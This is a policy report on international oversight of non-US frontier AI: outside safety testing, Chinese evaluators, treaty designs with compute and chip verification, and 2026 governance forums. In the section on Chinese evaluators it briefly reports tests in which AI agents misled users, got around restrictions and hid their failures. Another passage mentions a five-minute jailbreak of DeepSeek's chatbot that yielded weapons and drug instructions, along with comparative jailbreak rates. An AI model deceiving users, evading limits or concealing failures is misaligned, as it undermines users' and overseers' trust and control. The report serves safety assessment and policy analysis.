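The assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that outside tests could also inform a developer's decision to publish a model's weights. Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes reported on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. It later published them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. That decision was defensible given how far Kimi K3 trailed the leading models, and nobody outside China could have stopped it anyway. But if a future test found something much worse, the days between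 the launch of a service and the release of the weights would be the last chance to prevent the model from spreading. A developer that wanted to use outside testers without giving them early access could lengthen that interval.

### Whether anyone trusts a rival's tests

A Chinese developer would take a considerable risk by giving CAISI an unreleased model. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". CAISI is the government's main point of contact and a research partner for American companies, but its instructions for Chinese models are to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence".

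Western observers have doubts too. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. It notes that CAISI's trend lines show the American lead widening, while an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant.

How much the evaluator's neutrality matters depends on the finding. One September 2025 result was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The higher number is unsurprising, since Chinese law requires chatbots to uphold socialist values, but it depends on what the evaluator considers misleading, and an American government agency is not a neutral judge of that. Neutrality matters less when testing an attack on a browser, because the attack either works or fails.

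CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months for the period up to the end of 2025. The trend is less certain, and a claim that China is falling further behind needs more evidence than CAISI's chart.

DeepSeek has confirmed part of the security problem. According to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, the company's technical papers report a jailbreaking rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said an additional risk control system solved this. The project, which is critical of Beijing's claims to leadership on AI safety, tested the chatbot on DeepSeek's website and still got instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives, after a jailbreak that took about five minutes. UK AISI had reported that some unnamed models took up to seven hours to jailbreak. CAISI's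 gap between 94% and 8% is much larger than the one DeepSeek disclosed, but the tests differ, and both found DeepSeek's models weaker.

Credible tests may still not change many minds in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at GovAI, observes that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or even winning. She attributes this to a fear of losing a race, which leads people to give weight to evidence that confirms it.

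### What Chinese evaluators find

Chinese researchers who test for dangerous behaviour report findings similar to those of Western researchers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in 2025, and Import AI judged that the laboratory's results resembled those of Western laboratories. In October 2026 Reuters reported on tests in which Chinese AI agents misled users, got around restrictions and hid their failures, much like the behaviour that has caused concern in leading American systems.

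The social enterprise Concordia AI monitors these risks continuously. On 19 July 2026 it launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, and its newsletter, AI Safety in China, announced that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Beijing has a harder time dismissing a Chinese model's crossing of a threshold set by a Chinese organisation than a score from an American test.

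State-linked testers publish less. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, evaluated 15 code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that it rated two of them high risk, and that one concern was how often people without expertise could obtain complete attack code. CAISI and UK AISI have similar concerns about the same companies' models.

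CAICT also has a general safety benchmark that covers topics such as a model's desire for power and its hostility to humanity. But the May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, according to the newsletter ChinAI. In a later CAICT report, all 15 models tested for hallucination had rates above 10%. The hallucination results are useful to consumers but don't cover the more alarming topics.

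ChinAI reports that CAICT invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The certificates give companies a commercial reason to take part, but those that expect to do badly have a reason not to register. The published results may therefore make Chinese models as a whole look safer than they are.

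China also has the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, which it describes as its counterpart to the British and American institutes. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main function was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear set up to test frontier models. British and American testers could meet its members at conferences, but it had no test results for them to compare with their own.

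Some Chinese organisations have shown interest in changing this. At a United Nations summit in Geneva in July 2026, CAICT started an initiative for organisations around the world to pool their tests and evaluation capacity. The World Internet Conference's November report calls for coordinated safety evaluations that produce comparable and reviewable evidence. It also finds that most of the 24 countries it examined are weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at building institutions.

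Open-weight models would be the easiest place to start. CAICT and CAISI could agree on a set of tasks, download the same version of a GLM or DeepSeek model and test it separately, without either government having to reveal secrets to the other. If their results differed, they could look for the reason in the settings and scoring, since both would know they had tested the same file.

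## 2023 to 2026: treaty designs and the developers of states that stay out

A foreign government can learn from outside tests how dangerous a Chinese model is, but the tests give it no power over the developer. A treaty could help, because each government that joined would promise to control the developers on its own territory. But treaties generally bind only the states that accept them, so members would have to influence developers in other states by withholding what they can, mainly access to customers and chips.

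Three publications describe four designs for international AI governance, none of which is in force. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that certifies states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes two designs. One combines an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with a chip treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The other is an American-led alliance that would build frontier models together. The strictest design is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, published in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and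 want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction.

| Design | Who must join | Who checks | What a refuser loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | most large markets | national regulators, which an international body audits | customers, possibly chips |
| Agency and chip treaty | the main chip-supplying governments | an international agency that monitors companies and data centres | advanced chips |
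| Allied AI project | the United States and its chip-producing allies | mainly the US government | the newest chips and the shared models |
| Halt on superintelligence | the United States and China, then nearly everyone | coalition inspectors and national intelligence agencies | chips and chip-making equipment, then other trade |

### Certifying states instead of companies

Aviation regulation already works roughly the way Trager and colleagues want AI regulation to work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines, but leaves enforcement to its members. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. China uses the same standards and recognises foreign crew licences only if they were issued under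 rules that meet ICAO's minimum.

An International AI Organization (IAIO) would do the same for AI:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards, starting with threats to public safety, where their interests overlap most.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law. For example, it could require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for companies that train on a large scale, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.
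3. The IAIO certifies the state if its law meets the standards and its regulator can enforce them.
4. Members ban the import or sale of AI products whose supply chains include an uncertified state. They can also refuse to export chips to such states.

DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 all took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so this threshold would cover leading Chinese developers, whereas the American state laws do not. If China were certified, DeepSeek would apply to a Chinese regulator for a licence, describe its data, training method and hardware before it started, and have the model evaluated for risks. It would not have to show anything to foreign inspectors. If China were not certified, DeepSeek would have no duties under the scheme, but companies in member states could not sell products built on its models. DeepSeek could not lift that ban through its own conduct, because the IAIO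 would be assessing China rather than the company.

Mistral would need a licence from a French or European regulator. The United Arab Emirates could set up its own regulator or ask the IAIO to monitor TII and G42 on its behalf. Trager and colleagues intend this service for states without the means to run a specialised agency, and the Emirati authorities would still impose any penalties. An Emirati company could also train its models in a certified country, as G42 and its partners did with Jais in California, because the import rule depends on where the training took place.

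A trade ban also harms the country that imposes it, so members might leave enforcement to one another. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification. A state that kept buying from uncertified countries would then risk losing its own certification, so members would enforce the bans by default. But if a key market left, others might drop their bans too, and the arrangement could collapse.

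The bigger problem is that AI is software. Customs officers can stop a phone, but they don't inspect downloads, and a bank that writes its programs with Kimi K3 leaves little evidence of which model it used. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that trade controls would have to evolve. The spread of Chinese open-weight models since 2023 has made AI harder to control. An import ban would probably work against Alibaba's cloud services or Xiaomi's phones, but not against a company quietly using a downloaded model.

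### An agency and a treaty on chips

The international agency Belfield proposes would monitor companies and data centres directly, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear plants. Members would require developers to announce large training runs in advance, assess the risks and share their test results. The agency would also help countries get access to AI, as the IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy.

Much of the checking could happen remotely. In one method, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Inspectors might later visit the largest data centres to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring.

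A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would back these checks with limits on chip exports. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless the agency had found it compliant. Article III of the NPT similarly bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Belfield argues that a state that refused the checks could not get around the limits by stockpiling chips, because each generation becomes outdated within months or years. A state that later complied could start buying again.

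For this to work, members have to know where the chips are. Belfield would begin with a registry of individually numbered chips, which could rely on reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. With later chips, owners could show where a chip is by how fast it responds to a signal from a server. If the chip is 8,000 kilometres further from the server than its owner claims, the signal's round trip will take at least 53 milliseconds longer, because it cannot travel faster than light.

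The chip treaty needs few founding members, since the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the international network of AI safety institutes, which includes France. Mistral would then have to report large training runs, but probably not soon. Belfield notes that governments have been converging on a threshold of about 10²⁶ FLOP, far above what Mistral Large 4 probably needed.

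The Emirati developers TII and G42 would depend on their government for access to chips. In 2024 Belfield named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers without effective regulation of frontier AI, and expected that they might resent losing access. To keep that access, the Emirates would have to pass a law that satisfied the agency and admit the agency's auditors.

Belfield thinks China would probably stay out because of its general rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. DeepSeek would then face roughly the same restrictions as under the 2022 export controls, except that Beijing would know it could get the chips by joining. While China stayed out, DeepSeek could not buy the chips to train even a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which would be too small for the agency to examine if China joined and the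 threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP.

### An alliance that builds the models

In Belfield's other design, the United States would develop frontier AI jointly with its allies and leading companies. He expected in 2024 that by about 2030 the largest training runs would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could afford. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and in which each ally's level of access depends on its contribution. His possible members include Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia.

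The alliance would start with one computing cluster, probably in the United States and under American security rules. Members would use the resulting model through an API, or licensed companies in each country would host its weights. If the pilot succeeded, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the alliance first, and perhaps eventually only to the alliance. Private developers could legally continue on their own but would not have the chips to compete at the frontier.

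Mistral could become a partner, host the shared model under licence or keep training smaller models on older chips. Washington would consult Paris, but Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions. The allies would have some leverage because they could threaten to start a rival project with Dutch chip-making machines, East Asian chips and cheap French electricity. He considers a rival project their second-best option, since the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

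Belfield does not count the United Arab Emirates among the allied liberal democracies, so TII and G42 could probably get older chips at best. He leaves sharing the benefits with other countries to further research. He would exclude Chinese developers even if Beijing wanted them to take part, because he considers the risk of espionage too high. The alliance could still share edited risk assessments with China and accept inspections, to reassure it that there were no secret training runs.

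This design is meant to keep the allies ahead of outsiders more than to bind them. Belfield ranks the allied project above purely private or national ones on five of seven criteria, including safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. The top mark for peacefulness seems generous. By his own account, a rival that cannot win the race can only accept American dominance, negotiate or threaten to escalate. Such a rival might fear a surprise attack less if Washington had to persuade allies first, but that would not make it accept a permanent American lead.

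### A halt led by the United States and China

In the first three designs, developers continue to build more capable models under supervision, whereas Scher and colleagues would make them stop. Their proposed agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It also restricts research into better training methods, because developers could otherwise keep making progress with less compute.

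The upper limit is below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, about 5 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek could keep offering R1 but could not train another model on that scale. The same limit would apply to Mistral, TII and OpenAI. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The Chinese government might instead think the plan would preserve that lead, because everyone would stop training models above the limit while the best existing models were American.

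Members would use their intelligence agencies and police to find existing chips, drawing on sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep computing power above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to these facilities, at least at first, to check that the chips were running existing models and not training prohibited ones.

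A rough calculation shows what such a small cluster could do. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a common training format. If it manages half that in practice, 16 of them would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years, to reach the prohibited level. They would reach the lower threshold in two weeks. Someone could try to speed this up by linking several hidden clusters. Belfield cites an experiment in which spreading the training of a small model across separate machines made it only 1.7 to 2.3 times slower. Inspectors would therefore also have to look for groups of clusters that each stay below the limit.

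Checking compliance with the research ban would involve interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that these two could persuade nearly all other states to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or by threatening sanctions. States that still refused could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them worked towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control and non-proliferation agreements.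 If the Emirates refused to join, TII could therefore face active interference with its work, a far stronger measure than any in the other three designs.

### When partial coverage is worth having

Trager and colleagues would accept starting with a small group of members and expanding it later, whereas Scher and colleagues insist on near-universal coverage. They disagree partly because they consider different harms. Suppose ten developers each have the same small chance of causing a serious accident this year. Effective rules for nine of them would remove about nine tenths of the risk. But if a disaster follows as soon as anyone builds a certain kind of system, stopping nine developers only delays it until the tenth succeeds. Scher and colleagues put superintelligence in this category. They estimate that an American halt would delay it by about six months, and that a joint halt with China,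 without enforcement elsewhere, would delay it by perhaps a couple of years.

Even a government that wants global rules may prefer to stay out of them. Let *c* be what a state gives up by restraining its developers, *b* the extra safety it gains from that restraint, and *m* the value of what members withhold from outsiders. Joining is worthwhile if

b + m > c.

Much of the safety benefit goes to people in other countries, so a state's own benefit, *b*, may be smaller than its cost, *c*, even when the world as a whole gains. In that case, without *m*, each state would do better by free riding, or letting the others bear the cost. Trade and chip restrictions are meant to make *m* large enough to remove that advantage.

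Developers can also move their work to states without rules. Belfield warns of "compute havens", analogous to tax havens, and argues that states with strict rules would have no reason to sell them chips. As more states join a treaty, a haven can attract more business from developers who want to avoid the rules, but it loses access to more markets and suppliers. Whether the last few states join depends on which effect is stronger.

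Another worry is that the first states to join a treaty will bear its costs alone. A minimum-participation clause addresses this by bringing the treaty into force only once enough states, or enough of the important ones, have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, required eleven ratifications from parties that accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the substances it restricts. It also limited trade in those substances with non-members. Trager and colleagues note that American industry is thought to have supported the protocol partly because it wanted foreign competitors to follow the same rules.

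For AI, the effect of such a clause would depend on what it counts. Suppose a treaty could start only once states with two thirds of the world's notable models had joined. According to the United Nations panel's figures for 2025, the United States had 55% of these models, and all countries except China together had 72 of 107, or 67%. These countries would fall short with one model fewer, so China would come close to having a veto. If the clause instead counted computing power in large clusters, the United States would meet the threshold alone, with 75%. Governments would therefore choose computing power if they wanted the treaty to be able to start without China, and models if they did not.

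There is some evidence that trade incentives work. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties, which found that most had failed to produce their intended effects but that those with trade or finance provisions did better. The incentive is stronger for some developers than for others, however. Alibaba and Xiaomi have more to lose from a Western-led ban than DeepSeek, many of whose users live in countries that might not join the ban.

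### How long chips stay scarce and countable

Restrictions on chips work only if outsiders cannot make enough of their own and members can track the rest. One objection is that the restrictions push outsiders to build their own supply. Belfield replied in 2024 that American export controls had already created this incentive, that smuggling was fairly small, and that an independent Chinese supply was years if not decades away.

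He is right that a treaty might add little to China's existing incentive to build its own chip supply. But if China builds that supply, the treaty will no longer put pressure on Chinese developers, whichever policy led China to build it. DeepSeek's chip shortage in November 2026 suggests that this is still some way off, but Alibaba says it has begun training on its own chips. If Alibaba succeeds on a large scale, a chip treaty will still put pressure on France and the Emirates, which make no comparable chips, but not on China, which has most of the leading non-US developers.

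The halt on superintelligence depends less on Chinese chips being scarce and more on finding every large group of chips, because China would be a member and its factories would be monitored. Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Better algorithms weaken any limit on hardware. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the time until a developer could match GPT-5, with its estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using only 10²⁴ would be

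ln(66) / ln(3) ≈ 3.8 years.

A single breakthrough can reduce the compute needed for training faster. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough to train dangerous models, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring those computers would be wrong even if it were possible. This is their main reason for also restricting research, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

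Belfield acknowledges that his designs would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to train across many sites. DeepSeek released R1 four months after he wrote this. The allied project is especially vulnerable because its members would pool their money on the assumption that frontier models will cost more than almost any company can pay. If a competitor can build a nearly equal model for a few million dollars, the alliance might still have the best model, but it could not keep others from building dangerous ones.

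Import bans depend the least on chips, because European customers could refuse products built on a Chinese model wherever its chips came from. However, the licences that Trager and colleagues propose use a compute threshold, which regulators would have to keep adjusting as algorithms improved.

### Would China accept inspectors?

Verification means checking that a party does what it promised, without relying on its word. Agreement depends on it because few governments would hold back their own developers while suspecting that a rival was not doing the same. Scher and colleagues expect that without verification, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

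Trager and colleagues try to avoid sending foreign inspectors to DeepSeek or OpenAI. Each government would supervise its own companies, and the IAIO would examine only the government's laws and its capacity to enforce them. This protects commercial and military secrets but gives other countries less assurance. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its work to lift inspection and remarked that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might be less credible. China's assessments would be a hard case because they are unpublished and mainly cover what a model says. The IAIO would need at least confidential access to the regulator's evidence before it could certify anything about biological weapons.

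Belfield argues for patience on inspections. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came 13 years after its founding. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, until the two superpowers settled for satellites and other remote methods in the early 1970s. American companies have also resisted inspections. In the 1990s, pharmaceutical companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared it would expose their trade secrets. OpenAI and Google could raise the same objection to Chinese inspectors.

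Scher and colleagues' proposal requires China to accept the most intrusive inspections of all. It offers China a seat on the executive council and support for its independent efforts to check on the United States. They mainly argue that leaders who understood the risk of extinction would consider inspections worthwhile. They concede that as of mid-2025 neither government was concerned enough to agree to a halt. The proposal therefore depends on both governments changing their minds, which verification technology cannot bring about.

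Chinese government guidance warns of loss of control over AI, but it also treats foreign chip restrictions as a security risk, so China is unlikely to admit inspectors while those restrictions remain. A deal that gives China chips in return for inspections seems more plausible than inspections alone. Belfield's proposed chip treaty offers such a deal in principle, but he doubts that China would join the inspecting agency.

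### Duties without a vote

Smaller states might have to follow rules that larger ones wrote. Trager and colleagues would give seats on the IAIO's board to states with and without frontier developers, as well as to technical experts and civil society. They accept that powerful states may refuse to take part without extra influence, such as permanent seats or votes weighted by the size of their economies. One compromise is to follow the IAEA, which reserves board seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology at the time. Under a similar rule for AI, the Emirates could earn a seat if TII or G42 caught up with the leading developers.

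Belfield recognises that his chip treaty would attract the same criticism as the NPT, which divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole market and are likely to stay. Under a treaty, the Emirates would at least know what they had to do to buy chips. That would be an improvement, though the chip suppliers would still set the terms.

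Scher and colleagues keep the executive council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Other powerful states could join later, but there is no guarantee that France or the United Arab Emirates would be among them. The council's founding members would have to obey the same limits as everyone else, unlike under the NPT, which allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons. Mistral, OpenAI and DeepSeek would all have to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP, but at first only the United States and China could decide when any of them might start again.

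## Summer 2026: which companies and countries sit in the international forums

None of the treaty designs is in force, but governments and developers already discuss AI in several international forums, most of which met within about six weeks in the summer of 2026. Both states and companies can hold seats, and a country may have one kind of seat without the other. South Korea's president was a guest at the G7 summit in June, for example, but Naver, LG and Samsung were on none of the published lists of executives. Attendance also doesn't determine a company's obligations. Mistral's chief executive had lunch with the G7 leaders but took on no new duties, and DeepSeek has to obey Chinese law even though it was not invited.

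| Forum | States | Chinese government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 lunch on AI | G7 members and guests | absent | at least 12, seven of them non-US |
| UN Global Dialogue | all 193 UN members | present | one group of stakeholders among several |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Rwanda, Estonia, Singapore and others | not among the named members | eight named, seven of them American |
| Network of AI safety institutes | nine countries and the EU at its launch | absent | none |
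| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories | founder and host | no seats announced |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | absent | none among the signatories |

### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian, France, the leaders spent more than two hours at lunch with the heads of AI companies. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts only one earlier formal summit session between G7 leaders and business executives, at Deauville in 2011.

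Reports differ on the number of guests. Reuters named 11 in a list, carried by Euronext, that it called non-exhaustive. An Associated Press story published by WOKV, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026), adds Italy's Domyn, which brings the total to 12. The National (2026) also reported 12 invitations, while POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) counted 11 chief executives in the room.

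Five of the 12 companies are American or American-owned: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The other seven are Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan, Synthesia from Britain and Sarvam AI from India. If DeepMind counts as American, each of the other six G7 countries had one company present, and India had one as a guest.

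Nationality evidently mattered more than capability in determining which companies attended. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters and Black Forest Labs makes image generators, so neither competes with OpenAI on general-purpose models. Of the 15 leading non-US developers in this report's opening section, only Mistral and Cohere attended. The lists include no developer from China, South Korea or the Gulf, although the presidents of South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were among the leaders' guests (G7 Research Group, 2026).

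The G7 deliberately excluded China. According to POLITICO, the leaders and executives agreed that the West should cooperate on the most capable models to keep China at bay, and French president Emmanuel Macron said that "a couple of democracies" would define standards. Excluding China makes sense for a discussion of cyber defence against China but less sense for safety standards, because a standard that the G7 agrees with Mistral and OpenAI has no effect on the models that Moonshot gives away. The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, concluded that the summit had not settled whether the framework could claim universal legitimacy.

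The leaders' joint statement assigned work to officials, not developers. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts are to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

The G7's digital ministers met again online on the subject on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they discussed what developers could do to reduce risks at every stage, including before release, but that work with developers would be voluntary. A high-level group to coordinate the response to serious developments was only an option. South Korea, Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya joined the meeting for its other topic, the protection of minors, but not for the session on AI security. This put South Korea, which has three of the leading developers and a frontier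 AI law in force, in the same position as countries with neither.

The G7's older instrument, the questionnaire based on the Hiroshima code of conduct, has become somewhat more international. By October 2026, 31 organisations had answered the revised version, up from 19 in the first round in April 2025. Seven respondents were Japanese in each round, so the number from other countries doubled from 12 to 24.

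### Signing without one's government

France's efforts led to a declaration that both states and companies signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories of 9 November. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Four of the ten companies were from the United States (Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face), and the other six were Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

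The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. Companies are to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, with supervision by those authorities and independent evaluation.

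Only two of the ten companies that signed, Mistral and Cohere, have home governments that also signed and promised to help set up the framework that the companies accepted. OpenAI, for example, has promised to meet standards recognised by national authorities, but the American government has not promised to set any. The declaration is open to further signatures, so more of the companies' home governments could still join.

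### The United Nations forums

The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part.

Companies took part in the dialogue as stakeholders, alongside academics, technical experts and civil society groups. The programme included a plenary for all these groups, and the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and trained people. Most other groups put safety first. Many governments have no frontier developer to regulate, which probably explains why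 they care more about access to the technology.

The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to the Geneva dialogue, whereas President Trump had attended the G7 lunch, so the forum that included China got much less attention from the country with the most advanced developers. In a later expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants thought Geneva had given governments in the Global South their first real opportunity to influence AI governance, while others found the talk there too abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

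The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, chosen from candidates in 140 countries. They serve as individual experts, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. China therefore has the same limit as a country that has never trained a notable model. These rules suit a body that judges evidence, but they also mean that the panel cannot negotiate for any state or company. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they feared politicising the work.

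The AI for Good Global Commission gives companies a more formal role. The president of Rwanda, the chief executive of Salesforce and the head of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched it on 2 July. It has about 44 members, including heads of state, heads of UN agencies and business executives. Tanner and colleagues name executives from eight companies:

- five American companies that train their own general-purpose models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia;
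- Salesforce and the chip designer Qualcomm, also American;
- Cohere from Canada.

Cohere is the only non-US developer named. DeepSeek's absence matters less than it would in a body that wrote rules for frontier models, because the commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people without internet access.

### The safety institutes

Government testers have their own forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It started in November 2024 without China. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

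Developers have no seats in the network, which is sensible because its members test the developers' products. Both the Paris declaration and the G7 ministers' statement refer to the network's work, so its methods may become the basis for wider standards. If they do, the countries that host Mistral, Cohere, Naver, LG and Samsung will have helped to write them, and China will not have. The Chinese government would then have an easy reason to reject test results for Chinese models.

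### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts 12 Asian and ten African signatories, plus Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* matches those counts and adds Nicaragua. The Asian and African countries on that list include Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa.

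Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed the agreement later, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories. China's legislature had ratified the agreement by then, according to the blogger Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), which cites a foreign ministry briefing. Russia's government accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian outlet Klerk.

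The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) lists the organisation's aims as promoting cooperation and global governance, keeping AI beneficial, safe and equitable, and bringing its benefits to all humanity. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services. China Daily's summary doesn't mention any role or duties for companies. Alibaba and DeepSeek would have new obligations only if the members later agreed on rules and China wrote them into its own law.

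WAICO's membership covers only part of the AI industry. China had 33% of the notable models that the United Nations panel counted for 2025. The share for all WAICO members is between 33% and 45%, depending on how many of the models from outside the United States and China came from other member countries. The G7's share, calculated the same way, is between 55% and 67%. The difference in computing power is larger: WAICO countries have 15% to 25%, and G7 countries have 75% to 85%. To cover the frontier, WAICO would need the United States and the G7 would need China.

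Western experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise described WAICO as mostly an exercise in optics. They said it lacked high-level signatories, Western members and firm commitments, and had few African participants. Their point about commitments is stronger than the one about African participants, since ten of the 29 signatures were African. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) says that 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to the conference held that week, so many attended without joining.

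Membership may still be useful to the signatories. China presents itself as a partner that helps other countries build their own AI, and its developers' free models make that offer credible. For the government of Zambia or Laos, a model it can run on its own computers may be more useful than taking part in a dialogue on safety standards.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten more partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

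In November 2026, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, ten of the participants also signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to VOA (2026), they were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, energy supplies and networks that the supply chains depend on.

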